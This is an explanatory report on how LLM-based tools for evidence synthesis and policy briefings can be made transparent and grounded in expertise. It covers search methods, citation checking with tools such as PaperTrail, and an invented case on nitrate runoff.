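# Making AI decision-support tools transparent and grounded in expertise, for science and policy

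## What these tools do and what is asked of them

A decision-support tool is software that supplies evidence, analysis or forecasts to a person who makes the decision. Many such tools in government run on fixed rules or older statistical methods. The newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that generates text in reply to a prompt (the question or instruction a user types). Scientists and government analysts use these tools to find studies, summarise evidence, draft briefings and produce forecasts. Software that decides individual cases by itself, for instance by refusing a benefit claim, is a separate subject with its own law and literature.

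Because people act on the results, researchers and public bodies want these tools to be transparent and to have domain grounding. Domain grounding means basing a tool's output on a field's own sources, methods and standards of evidence, and on tests by its experts. Both terms have more than one meaning, and a tool can be transparent or grounded in one sense but not in another.

### Five kinds of tool

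A literature question-answering tool, such as Elicit, takes a question in ordinary language and returns a summary of the research with its sources. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, from early 2026, describes Elicit and its competitor SciSpace as attempts to handle a whole review at once, from the search through the choice of studies to the synthesis.

Other tools support only parts of that work. Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining existing studies by a stated method, and its best-known form is the systematic review. In medicine a review typically takes 10 to 14 months, and the slowest part is screening, in which two or three people read the titles and abstracts of what may be tens of thousands of papers. According to The New Republic, Nested Knowledge resembles the specialised software reviewers already trust, with AI features added.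 Some older software only ranks abstracts by how likely they are to be relevant and leaves every decision to the reviewer. McMaster Health Forum's *AI for policy* lists this kind of ranking among the ways its own synthesis teams use AI. In "living" syntheses, which teams keep updating as new studies appear, *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026) found that AI was used most often at two other stages, extracting data and assessing each study's risk of bias.

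Searches for policy evidence have to cover reports from governments and charities as well as academic journal articles. Most AI tools for literature focus on journal articles, as Overton's *AI for policy* pointed out in 2024. (Overton sells data on policy documents, so it has a commercial interest in this point.) Policy Atlas, which the British charity Nesta is building, covers both. According to its *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, it retrieves documents, screens them for relevance, sorts them by type of evidence, extracts interventions, outcomes and effect sizes, and writes a summary.

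Governments also use AI to read and assess public submissions to consultations and inquiries. The Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025) reports that such tools save substantial time, but doesn't name any. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) describes a similar tool in the British health service, the NHS user research finder. Its users upload studies of what people need from a service, an LLM summarises them, and the users review and edit the summaries.

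Numerical forecasting differs somewhat from the other tasks because it needs no LLM and its output is a number that can be checked against later events. Better decision making and forecasting, counted together, are the second most common aim among the 200 government uses of AI in the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Forecasts also illustrate calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out to be right. If a calibrated tool gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them.

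### From a proposal in 2023 to everyday use

In 2023 Chris Tyler, a former science adviser in the House of Commons, and eight co-authors made an early case for AI in science advice in a *Nature* commentary, *AI tools as science policy advisers?* They singled out evidence synthesis and the drafting of policy briefs, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre to which two of them belonged. In Copyright Clearance Center's interview *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* (2024), Tyler said he used to spend a great deal of time scoping new inquiries for parliamentary committees, and he expected the tools to "speed up a lot of the donkey work component of science advice". In December 2025 the Australian Academy of Science still focused on the same two tasks, and said the tools could not yet weigh information as well as a human expert.

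Researchers have taken up the tools quickly. Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* reports that, in a survey of more than 2,400 researchers by the publisher Wiley, use of AI rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, and use for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%. Cursor's *Elsevier reports* gives a figure of only 58% for AI use, from a survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier. The gap probably reflects who answered and how the publishers worded the question, so the exact level is uncertain. The Elsevier survey is more useful for understanding what researchers use AI for. In it, 61% of respondents used AI mainly to find recent research, and 51% found it useful for collecting and summarising literature, which is close to the synthesis that Tyler and his co-authors had in mind.

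AI use is more uneven in government. Semafor's *More employees using AI, survey finds* (2026) reports Gallup polling in which 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024, and 21% used it frequently. In the UK's *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, which 343,961 officials answered, 27% of staff in the median organisation said that AI saved them an hour or more a week. Re:State's *Why we should listen to the civil servants* (2026) reports that among the main departments this figure ranged from 22% at the tax authority to 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has since disbanded.

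Japanese officials reported saving an average of 110 minutes a week with Gennai, the government's own generative AI platform. Many said it helped them produce rough drafts and find information in large volumes of documents, according to Jiji Press' *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026). The average warrants some caution. Only 6,439 of the roughly 180,000 people with access answered, and 31.2% of respondents used the platform rarely or never, according to UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week*, which cites *The Japan Times*.

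These figures count users, or hours that users believe they saved. They do not measure how often the resulting text was right. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which was surprised at how little is known about whether AI tools work well, even in purely technical terms.

Officials may have a chatbot without using it to make policy. Across its 200 cases, the OECD found relatively little use of AI in policymaking and policy evaluation, and found LLMs less common than older techniques. But a count of government projects misses officials who open a chatbot in a browser, and they do not always admit to doing so. Crowley, Wright and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 US state legislators between August 2024 and July 2025 for *A Mixed-Methods Study of Policymakers’ Adoption of AI*. Eight said they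 used AI in their legislative work, 21 said they did not, and 16 preferred not to say. Even if everyone who answered was truthful, the real number of users could be anywhere from 8 to 24.

### An invented case: planted strips along streams

In this invented case, a team in a ministry wants to know whether planted strips along streams reduce nitrate in runoff from farm fields. Nitrate comes from fertiliser and manure, and too much of it makes water unsafe to drink. An analyst asks a decision-support tool, which drafts a briefing for the minister. The briefing contains 40 factual claims. Some have more than one citation, so there are 50 claim-citation pairs.

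Two standard measures apply to such a briefing. Citation recall is the share of claims (40 in the invented briefing) that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations (50 in the invented briefing) that support the claim the tool attached them to. If a claim about strip width cites both a sound field trial that fully supports it and an irrelevant paper on soil erosion, the claim still counts in full towards recall, but the irrelevant citation lowers precision by two percentage points.

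### How an answer comes about, and where errors enter

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) defines a language model as a statistical model of human language that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. When an LLM answers without retrieving documents, software splits the prompt into tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer depends on patterns the model learned in training, so it can be out of date, or wrong about subjects that the training text barely covered.

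LLMs generate references in the same way, producing a plausible author, journal and year because those tokens are probable. This can produce fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025) lists made-up references among the well-known faults of LLMs, along with inaccurate summaries and false claims in an authoritative tone. Some fabricated references have since reached official documents. An LLM's confident tone is not evidence that its claims are true. Colangelo and Galli (2026), in *The sophist in the server*, recount how an LLM gave them a polished explanation of a biological puzzle and then, when asked, argued the opposite with equal confidence.

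In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the tool searches a set of documents and then has an LLM write an answer from what it found. Readers can check the answer against those documents, but the method also adds steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. *The question.* The analyst types a prompt, and its wording can steer the result. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, tested LLMs with prompts of the sort that officials might write and changed only details such as the politician whom the answer was for. In one test, a switch between a centre-left and a centre-right German politician reversed the answer on which policy the evidence most strongly supports, although the prompt repeatedly demanded an evidence-based answer. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* presents the tests as small, and in other cases similar changes made no such difference.
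2. *The search.* The tool looks through the documents it can reach, which are rarely all that exist. Much of the literature sits behind journal paywalls. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence-synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, told The New Republic that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched".
3. *The selection.* The tool ranks what it found and keeps part of it. A document can be highly relevant and still be weak evidence. In the invented case, a leaflet from a seed company and a ten-year field trial might match the question about strips equally well.
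4. *The reading.* The tool extracts findings from the chosen documents. Nesta had tuned this step in Policy Atlas to single studies, and it ran into trouble with systematic reviews, which report combined results in place of one sample and one effect. Nesta had to build a separate procedure for them.
5. *The writing.* The LLM generates the answer from the question and the retrieved passages, still by predicting tokens. It can drop a qualification ("on sandy soils") or fill a gap with something from its training.
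6. *The citation.* The tool attaches sources to claims. The source may be real and still not support the sentence.

Errors at the start of this chain are harder to notice than errors at the end. An analyst who opens all 50 citations in the invented briefing can find the ones that do not fit, but cannot tell from them which studies the search missed. Repeating the search helps a little. The New Republic reports that the same query, run at a different time or slightly reworded, can bring up different studies and results. Yet when its writer asked Elicit several times, in different words, whether vaccines cause autism, the answer was always that there is no association. Answers probably vary less where nearly all the studies agree, which may not be the case for the stream strips.

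The person who reads a tool's final output may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The usual proposed remedy is human oversight, meaning arrangements that let named people understand, check, correct, override or stop the tool.

### Four meanings of "transparent"

People who call for transparency may want any of four kinds of information, and someone who most needs one kind may have little use for another.

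| What is open to view | In the invented stream-strip case | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's construction | The model, the databases and the rules for choosing studies | The outside reviewer, who judges the method |
| The origin of a given answer | The passage in a field trial that lies behind one claim about nitrate | The analyst, who has to check and correct the draft |
| How sure the answer is | Whether the main finding rests on many good trials or on two small ones | The minister, who has to decide how far to rely on it |
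| The fact of use | A note that an AI tool drafted the briefing | The public, which otherwise has no way of knowing |

Openness about how a tool is built is the kind of transparency most easily mistaken for the others. Policy Atlas is open source, so a reviewer can inspect its code. In an early version, however, an LLM rated evidence out of five stars, and users could not tell how it had arrived at the rating. Nesta changed the design to show the type of evidence separately from the score, together with the LLM's explanation of why it chose that type. This is an improvement, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the classification. To find out where an answer came from, users need provenance, which is the recorded path from a statement in the output back to the source passage and the processing steps behind it.

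"How sure" can refer to the certainty of the evidence or to a tool's confidence in its own output. Certainty of evidence is how much confidence a body of studies justifies in a finding, whoever or whatever summarises it. If only two small trials of stream strips existed, certainty would be low even in a flawless summary. A tool's confidence is about whether its own output is correct, and calibration tests how well that confidence matches the tool's accuracy. A tool might be 95% confident that a document is an expert opinion, and be correct, even if the expert is wrong. A tool can also decline to answer when its evidence or confidence is too weak, which is called abstention.

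Disclosing whether AI was used requires deciding what counts as use. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spent one to two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. His ministry, answering a freedom of information request from AlgorithmWatch, said he had used no AI chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be true, depending on what "function" means, but the second alone would mislead a citizen. In a survey of more than 2,000 British adults by the software company Pega, 48% said clearer information about when and where government uses AI would make them more confident, according to TechRadar's *Citizens want the benefits of AI* (2026).

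### Grounding in sources and grounding in judgement

Domain grounding also has two senses. A tool is grounded in sources when its answers come from material that the field regards as sound. It is grounded in expert judgement when people who know the field have shaped its methods and tested its output. Developers can achieve the first largely by restricting what the tool can search, but the second takes experts' time and is easier to skip.

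Crowley and colleagues built the Results First AI Assistant for US policymakers. It draws on the Results First Clearinghouse, a database that combines programme ratings from nine independent clearinghouses in fields such as criminal justice, education and child welfare. Specialists' judgement enters through these ratings, before any AI is involved. The developers consulted 13 current or former officials and staff of policy associations on what the tool should do, and had seven government officials try a prototype. The seven officials praised its speed and ease of use, and asked for clearer explanations of how it weighted different sources. They could judge whether the tool suited their work, but it would take a prevention scientist to judge whether it had represented a study of a drug-prevention programme correctly.

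In the invented case, restricting the tool to peer-reviewed field trials would ground it in sources. Its briefing could then report accurately that strips reduced nitrate in most of the trials and still mislead the minister. A hydrologist reading the draft would ask whether drainage pipes run under the farms, since a pipe can carry water beneath a planted strip and straight into the stream.

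## Choosing the sources and building in the field's knowledge

Comparing a tool's search results with a list drawn up by experts can reveal which studies the search missed, which checking the briefing's citations cannot do. In the invented case, suppose experts on farm runoff list 60 relevant studies and the tool finds 45 of them. Its retrieval recall, the share of relevant documents found, is 45/60, or 75%. Suppose also that the 45 studies report an average nitrate reduction of 40%, and the missing 15 an average of 10%. The average over all 60 is then (45 × 40 + 15 × 10) / 60 = 32.5%, but the briefing would give the minister a figure of 40%, even if it described all 45 studies correctly.

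The error in the briefing depends on which studies are missing as well as how many. If the missing 15 also averaged 40%, the briefing would still give the right figure. But searches rarely miss studies at random. A trial in which the strips had little effect may appear only as a report on an agency's website. A tool that searches only journals would then miss mostly trials with weak results.

### The open web or a curated collection

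A tool that searches the open web can find new work, as well as reports that no journal published, but it can also return marketing material such as a seed company's leaflet. A curated collection is less likely to contain poor sources because someone has chosen what to include, but a tool limited to that collection will miss anything they left out.

Conservation Evidence is a heavily curated database run from the University of Cambridge. Its staff have collected more than 8,800 studies of actions meant to protect wildlife and habitats, and have summarised the evidence for each of the 2,250 actions that at least one study tests. *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (Iyer, Christie and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs could answer questions from the database. One LLM wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from the summaries, and automatic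 filtering left 1,867 of them, which ten LLMs then answered. With no documents, the LLMs got between 62.6% and 69.8% right. With two documents per question, found by the best of three search methods, they got 80.1% to 90.2%. When given the right document, they got 90.4% to 95.3%.

To compare the LLMs with people, two members of the Conservation Evidence team picked 45 clear questions, and six of their colleagues answered them using the database. The experts averaged 94.8%. The LLMs scored between 86.7% and 97.8% with the best search method, and only the weakest did significantly worse than the experts. The test had so few questions and people that it could have missed moderate differences.

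These results are encouraging for a narrow task. Every question came from the database, so the database always contained the answer, which a ministry cannot assume about its own questions. Choosing among four options is also easier than writing a briefing. The experiment compared a curated collection with an LLM's memory, not with the open web. The ten LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher without any documents.

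*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a comparison with web search. This preprint describes a RAG tool that draws on 45 million open-access papers, and a test set of 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. The tool improved on Perplexity Pro, a commercial web-search tool, by 10%. Adding the tool's search to GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM, raised the correctness of the model's answers by 12%. Without search, GPT-4o fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations.

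Sixteen scientists also compared the tool's answers with 108 answers by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time, and GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. These preferences reflect coverage and organisation as well as accuracy. *Nature* has since accepted the paper, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement by Ai2, the laboratory that helped build the tool. The comparison with Perplexity Pro does not isolate the effect of the collection, because OpenScholar also has its own methods for ranking passages and revising drafts, and runs its own web search, restricted to academic sites.

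Some climate tools use a much smaller collection, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. *chatClimate* (2023) compared three chatbots on 13 questions: one that used only IPCC reports, a hybrid that could also use what the LLM had learned in training, and plain GPT-4. IPCC authors on the project's own team judged the answers. Asked whether it was still possible to limit warming to 1.5°C, both chatbots with access to the reports gave the size and timing of the necessary emission cuts, while GPT-4 gave a more general answer. Thirteen questions are too few to estimate an error rate.

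The developers instructed the reports-only chatbot to reply "I don't know" if the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. But an LLM can only use the passages that the search returned. *Common errors in Generative AI systems used for knowledge extraction* (2024) describes how ChatClimate, running on GPT-4, listed key climate indicators but added that the report lacked enough detail, although the report contains a detailed list. Another tool, IPCC Chat, answered that the reports had no such list. An analyst therefore has to check a claim that evidence is missing as carefully as any other claim.

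With hybrid tools, readers also can't always tell from a citation which parts of an answer came from the cited source. ChatClimate's answers differed depending on whether the user allowed the LLM to add its own knowledge, yet both versions cited the same place in the same report.

### Abstracts or full text

Databases often offer an article's abstract for free even when the full article is behind a paywall. A tool that reads abstracts can therefore cover more studies at lower cost. Tools such as Elicit and SciSpace often work this way, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025).

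Abstracts leave out much of the information needed to judge whether a result applies elsewhere. For example, the abstract of a field trial might report a 40% reduction in nitrate, while only the methods section mentions that the fields had no drainage pipes. A claim based on the abstract would match its source but be wrong for farms with pipes.

Full text solves this only where the tool can get it. OpenScholar's web search adds the whole article if it is open-access and only the abstract otherwise. Unless a tool shows which it used, users cannot tell a claim based on a whole article from one based on an abstract. For Conservation Evidence, specialists read the studies and write summaries for the tool to search. Its good results therefore do not show that an LLM could have read the original papers as well as the specialists did.

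### Keyword, embedding or combined search

Keyword search finds documents that contain the words in the query. Iyer and colleagues used a standard formula that scores each document by how often those words appear in it, adjusted for the document's length. Reviewers can record a keyword search and repeat it exactly, which matters in a systematic review. But it can miss relevant documents that use different words. For example, researchers may write "riparian buffer" or "vegetated filter strip" where the ministry writes "planted strip".

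Embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and returns those closest to the query. It can match "riparian buffer" with "planted strip". But if the query is about nitrate, it may return a study of the right kind of strip that measured phosphorus instead. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a workshop briefing that the IPCC has not endorsed, embedding models can confuse distinct scientific concepts and work less well in languages other than English.

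A combined search uses both methods. Iyer and colleagues took the five best documents from each, then used another model, called a reranker, to compare them with the question and keep two.

| Search method | Found the right document (1,867 questions) | Found the right document (45 questions) | GPT-4o's correct answers (1,867 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 61.8% | 71.1% | 83.2% |
| Embedding | 75.2% | 80.0% | 86.1% |
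| Combined | 83.2% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Human experts | not tested | 87.8% | not applicable |

The two basic methods failed in different ways. Embedding search found at least one document from the right topic area for 85.8% of the questions, about ten percentage points more often than it found the right document. Keyword search found one from the right area for 62.7%, so when it didn't find the right document, it usually found nothing on the topic. An analyst would probably spot an answer based on an unrelated document more easily than one based on the wrong document on the right topic.

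GPT-4o gave the right answer more often than the searches found the right document. With keyword search, it answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, although the search found the right document for only 61.8%, so it answered at least 21.4% of the questions correctly without that document. Iyer and colleagues think this is because the summaries overlap. What the LLM learned in training and lucky guesses probably helped too. Developers need to test the search separately from the answers, because a high score on answers can hide a poor search. That will matter once someone asks about a subject that the LLM's training barely covered.

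### Splitting and ranking the documents

Long articles usually cover much more than the question, so many tools split them into passages. OpenScholar cuts the text of each paper into blocks of 250 words and adds the paper's title to each block, which produces 234 million passages. Short passages make it easier to find where a paper answers a question, but they can separate a result from its conditions. In the invented case, the sentence about nitrate and the sentence about drainage pipes could easily fall into different blocks, and the search might return only one.

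OpenScholar ranks passages in two rounds. A fast model, which has encoded every passage in advance, picks the 100 closest to the question. The tool adds papers from a web search and from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, a large index of research. A slower model then reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. The final ranking also considers citation counts and includes at most three passages per paper. After drafting an answer, the LLM writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies something missing, the tool searches again.

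Citation counts favour older and better-known work. A new trial that contradicts ten famous ones starts with no citations, so it may never reach the LLM. According to the IPCC briefing, a high count can also reflect controversy about a paper. Only human experts can judge whether it does.

Tools also limit how many documents the LLM reads. *AI for IPCC*, Chowdhary's proposal for an open-source alternative to the commercial tools, lists Consensus as filtering 1,500 papers and summarising the top 20, and SciSpace as using 5 to 20 per summary. If the tool in the invented case found 45 of the 60 relevant studies but passed only 20 to the LLM, just a third of the relevant studies could influence the briefing. Retrieval recall would still be 75%, so developers should measure recall again after ranking.

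Giving the LLM everything can also make it less accurate. In the Conservation Evidence experiment, adding one irrelevant document to the right one lowered every LLM's accuracy, by 0.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 4.3 for the weakest LLM. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and Sun, 2025) tested 24 LLMs on the same studies that clinical experts had used in systematic reviews, and most of the LLMs tended to do worse as the text grew longer. A tool can avoid part of this problem by extracting each study's results separately before writing a summary.

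### Retractions and updates

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously wrong. A tool that stores its own collection of papers will keep using a retracted one until someone updates the collection. An analyst who checks the tool's claim against the stored paper won't discover the retraction, because the two will match. The LLM may also have learned the paper's findings in training, in which case it can still repeat them after developers remove the paper from the collection. Developers can regularly check the collection against lists of retracted papers, and analysts can check the cited papers again before a briefing goes out.

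Even sound papers go out of date. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* cites a US government study in which half of 17 clinical guidelines became outdated within a couple of years. According to the IPCC briefing, the literature on climate change doubles roughly every five to six years, so a collection that hasn't been updated for that long lacks about half of the published research. IPCC assessment cycles generally last seven years, so a tool that uses only the panel's main reports will regularly fall this far behind.

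One advantage of a fixed collection is that other people can repeat the search and get the same documents. Asai and colleagues built a collection with papers up to October 2024, but ran their main tests on an older version that ended in January 2023. A tool can stay up to date and still give repeatable searches if its developers keep dated versions of the collection and label each answer with the date of the version it used. The minister's team would then at least know that a trial from last spring was too recent to be in the briefing.

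### Adapting the model to the field

Developers can train a model further on a field's own texts, and the case for doing so is fairly good for models that search and sort documents. Asai and colleagues trained OpenScholar's search model on scientific papers because general-purpose search models often struggle with unfamiliar material. Al Khourdajie describes a similar use of ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate texts, to classify documents. But training on a field's texts does not always involve its experts. For example, OpenScholar's developers trained its ranking model on relevance scores from 1 to 5 that another LLM had assigned to passages.

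The evidence is weaker for the LLM that writes the answer. OpenScholar's small LLM, trained on answers the system had generated, beat GPT-4o by 5% in correctness. But GPT-4o improved by 12% when it used OpenScholar's search and revision steps, with no extra training. This suggests that the search and revision steps mattered more than the special training. In medicine, Polzak and colleagues found that further training on medical knowledge lowered accuracy. None of the 24 LLMs they tested, medical or general, was as sceptical of low-quality findings as human experts were. An LLM may learn a field's vocabulary, and so sound more like a specialist, without learning the field's standards of evidence.

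Specialised LLMs also become outdated. In the Conservation Evidence experiment, an older LLM derived from one released in 2022 did markedly worse than all ten of the newer ones, including small and cheap ones. A ministry with a limited budget would probably gain more from a good collection and a well-tested search than from a specialised LLM, since it can keep both when it replaces the LLM.

### What the search leaves out

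Coverage varies by subject, so a tool's average accuracy may not apply to the subject at hand. In the Conservation Evidence experiment, the searches did worst on Mediterranean farmland, and the LLMs' answers were among the weakest on reptiles and on butterflies and moths. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) found that LLMs tested on the international list of species at risk of extinction favoured charismatic vertebrates.

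Paywalls create one such gap. OpenScholar's collection contains only open-access papers, and a ministry that wanted more would need publishers to license their text for processing by a tool. Reports published outside journals are another gap, especially for questions about what a policy achieved, because the evaluations often appear nowhere else. These reports also vary more in quality than journal papers, and according to the IPCC briefing, the panel has no standard method for assessing sources that have not been peer reviewed.

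The overwhelming majority of references in IPCC reports are in English, and authors can use a source in another language only if it has an English summary or abstract. A tool that searches those reports inherits this imbalance. AI could also reduce it, since embedding search can match texts across languages and LLMs can translate abstracts. But these methods work less well outside English, so someone who reads the language should check a sample of what the tool finds and what it rejects.

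Indigenous knowledge is harder to include. Communities often pass it on orally, within their own languages and institutions, so much of it isn't in any database. Adding it to one raises questions of consent and control, because Indigenous peoples claim authority over how others use their knowledge. Many also object when institutions merge it with local knowledge, which, as the IPCC defines it, everyone has about the place where they live.

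IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, holds workshops with Indigenous peoples and local communities throughout each assessment, under rules on consent. It also issues public calls for material that is hard to find in journals, and an online call for its 2019 global assessment brought in 1,199 additional documents. In the invented case, the ministry could ask farmers where their drainage pipes run, since published studies are unlikely to record this.

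### How experts can help

Experts can write the search terms before the tool runs its first search. In the invented case, a hydrologist would supply the other names for planted strips and add "tile drainage", a common term for the pipes. Al Khourdajie describes projects in which specialists started from the outline of a report, added queries from their own subjects, and took more keywords from important papers. These wider searches find more of the relevant studies but can also bring in a lot of irrelevant material.

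Experts can then help sort the results. They label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from the labels to rank the rest. In a variant called active learning, the classifier keeps updating its ranking as people screen more documents, so that those likely to be relevant come up sooner. This takes less time than reading everything, but if the sample leaves out some kinds of relevant document, the classifier may miss them too.

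Specialists may also want fewer sources than a tool offers. In *CLINB* (2025), a test set built from questions people had asked ChatClimate, LLM-written answers averaged 9.2 references, while expert-edited answers averaged 4.8. Some of the removed references may have been redundant rather than wrong.

A search can start from studies that experts already know. Chowdhary proposes beginning with a few central papers on each topic, following their citations backwards and forwards, and adding papers with similar content. The project aims to find at least 90% of the papers that earlier IPCC reports cited. That would be a useful check, but those reports are an imperfect standard. IPCC authors cited around 15% of the climate studies indexed in the Web of Science database in their latest assessment, compared with 60% in their first. Some of the rest were presumably less important, but the authors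 may never have seen others. Human searches can miss many studies. An AI-assisted survey cited by Chowdhary found 28,976 studies on removing carbon dioxide from the air, three to four times as many as earlier counts.

Experts can also use their list to measure retrieval recall, but only with studies that they did not give the tool as starting points. In the invented case, they could give the tool 20 of their 60 studies and test whether it finds the other 40, which should include agency reports, work in other languages and trials in which the strips failed.

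## Tracing each claim to its source

A tool can find every relevant study and still cite one for a claim it doesn't support. An analyst can catch such errors by applying four tests to each claim, starting with the quickest. Suppose the invented briefing cites a field trial for the claim that planted strips reduce nitrate in runoff by 40%.

1. *Does the source exist?* The analyst looks up the trial. This catches fabricated references, but a real trial can pass and have nothing to do with the claim.
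2. *Does the cited passage support the claim?* The trial may have measured phosphorus instead of nitrate.
3. *Is the claim as strong as the passage?* The passage may report a 40% reduction on sandy soils in two wet summers, while the briefing mentions neither condition.
4. *Did the tool leave out contrary or qualifying material?* The same paper may report that the strips did almost nothing on fields with drainage pipes, or another trial may have found no effect at all.

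The third test should allow "partial" as an answer, as well as yes and no. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, distinguish whether a passage is relevant from whether it is sufficient. For example, a company's policy might require regular reviews of who can access a system without making anyone responsible for them. Their tool labels this as partial coverage and lists what is missing. A yes-or-no label would either give false assurance by counting it as full coverage or create unnecessary work by counting it as absent. In the invented briefing, a "partial" label would prompt the analyst to add "on sandy soils", whereas "unsupported" might lead them to delete a useful finding.

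Scores can hide failures of the fourth test. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests citations in Chinese legal research reports, labels minor omissions but gives those citations the same points as ones fully consistent with their sources. Whether an omission is minor also depends on the reader's question. A sentence about drainage pipes may be a detail in the original paper but decisive for the ministry.

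### Three levels of provenance

Document-level provenance links a statement to a whole work. For a statement about a trial, the reader can confirm that the trial exists and that the journal hasn't retracted the article, but has to search the article for the result. Passage-level provenance links the statement to a passage, so the reader can check whether the statement overstates it. Claim-level provenance breaks the text into single claims and links each one to its own evidence.

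Suppose a sentence in the invented briefing reads "Planted strips cut nitrate by 40% and cost farmers little", but the cited trial measured only nitrate. With a document-level citation, the whole sentence looks supported. A link to the passage shows the nitrate result, but the reader still has to notice that the passage doesn't mention costs. A claim-level check treats the cost as a separate claim and flags it as unsupported. It can also list findings in the source that the briefing left out.

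Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report in *PaperTrail* that most existing systems link to sources by document, paragraph or sentence. Their tool, also called PaperTrail, links individual claims. It infers the links after an LLM has written the answer, by looking for matching statements in the source papers. A match shows that a paper contains the claim, but not that the LLM took the claim from that paper. This is enough for an analyst checking whether the source supports the claim, but a developer investigating why the tool made an error needs a record of what the LLM read.

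### How a claim-checking pipeline works

PaperTrail, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, answers questions about a fixed set of papers and then checks its answers.

1. *Prepare the sources.* Before anyone asks a question, an LLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads each paper paragraph by paragraph and extracts its claims. Each claim has to be a single checkable statement that is faithful to the text and makes sense out of context. Software then compares the claim with the paper's sentences, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1, and stores those above 0.75 as possible evidence, along with the sentences around them.
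2. *Split the answer.* After one LLM has answered the user's question, a second LLM call breaks the answer into claims and any evidence that the answer gives for them.
3. *Match the claims.* Embedding search narrows the stored claims to those closest to the question, and an LLM selects the relevant ones. The LLM then pairs each claim in the answer with the paper claim that means the same thing, if there is one.
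4. *Judge support.* The software compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence from the papers, and flags it as possibly unsupported if the similarity is below 0.55. The developers chose this permissive threshold after trials on five examples, partly so that users wouldn't see too many warnings.
5. *Show the result.* Relevant paper claims that appear in the answer go on teal cards, and those that the answer omits go on red ones. A bar shows what share of the relevant claims the answer included.

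Any of these steps can introduce errors. In a test on 50 biomedical abstracts, the extraction step recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. On a second dataset, whose reference claims came from another LLM, it recovered 62%. A missed claim can't appear on a red card, so the list of omissions may be incomplete. The tool also can't list contrary findings from papers outside its collection. An "unsupported" flag may mean that the LLM made something up or that the matching step failed to find evidence that exists.

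Similarity is also a weak test of support. "Strips reduced nitrate" and "strips did not reduce nitrate" use nearly the same words, so a similarity score may barely distinguish them. Many other checkers test for entailment, meaning whether the claim must be true if the passage is. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) first have an LLM copy every passage that might support a sentence. Software confirms that the copied words appear in the source, and the LLM then judges whether the passages together entail the whole sentence.

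Some pipelines also try to repair citations. The pipeline in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better source among the other passages the tool retrieved, checks the best candidate, and moves the citation only if that candidate passes. If no candidate passes, it flags the sentence but doesn't delete it. This can fix a citation that points to the wrong paper. But a search for passages that support a sentence will not find the ones that contradict it, so a repaired citation still needs the fourth test.

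### What happened when researchers used PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Every participant used both PaperTrail and a comparison interface with ordinary citations, where clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source passage word for word.

Participants edited two LLM-written drafts of about 300 words each. One compared four papers on Mars missions, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers as they worked. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each draft. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, but the researchers randomised which interface came first.

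To measure reliance, they compared each final text with its draft:

Reliance = 1 − (word changes between draft and final text) / (number of words in the longer of the two)

A reliance score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The formula ignores common words such as "the". If the draft and the final text each had 150 other words, and the participant had replaced 30 of them, the score would be 0.8.

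| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in their own edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
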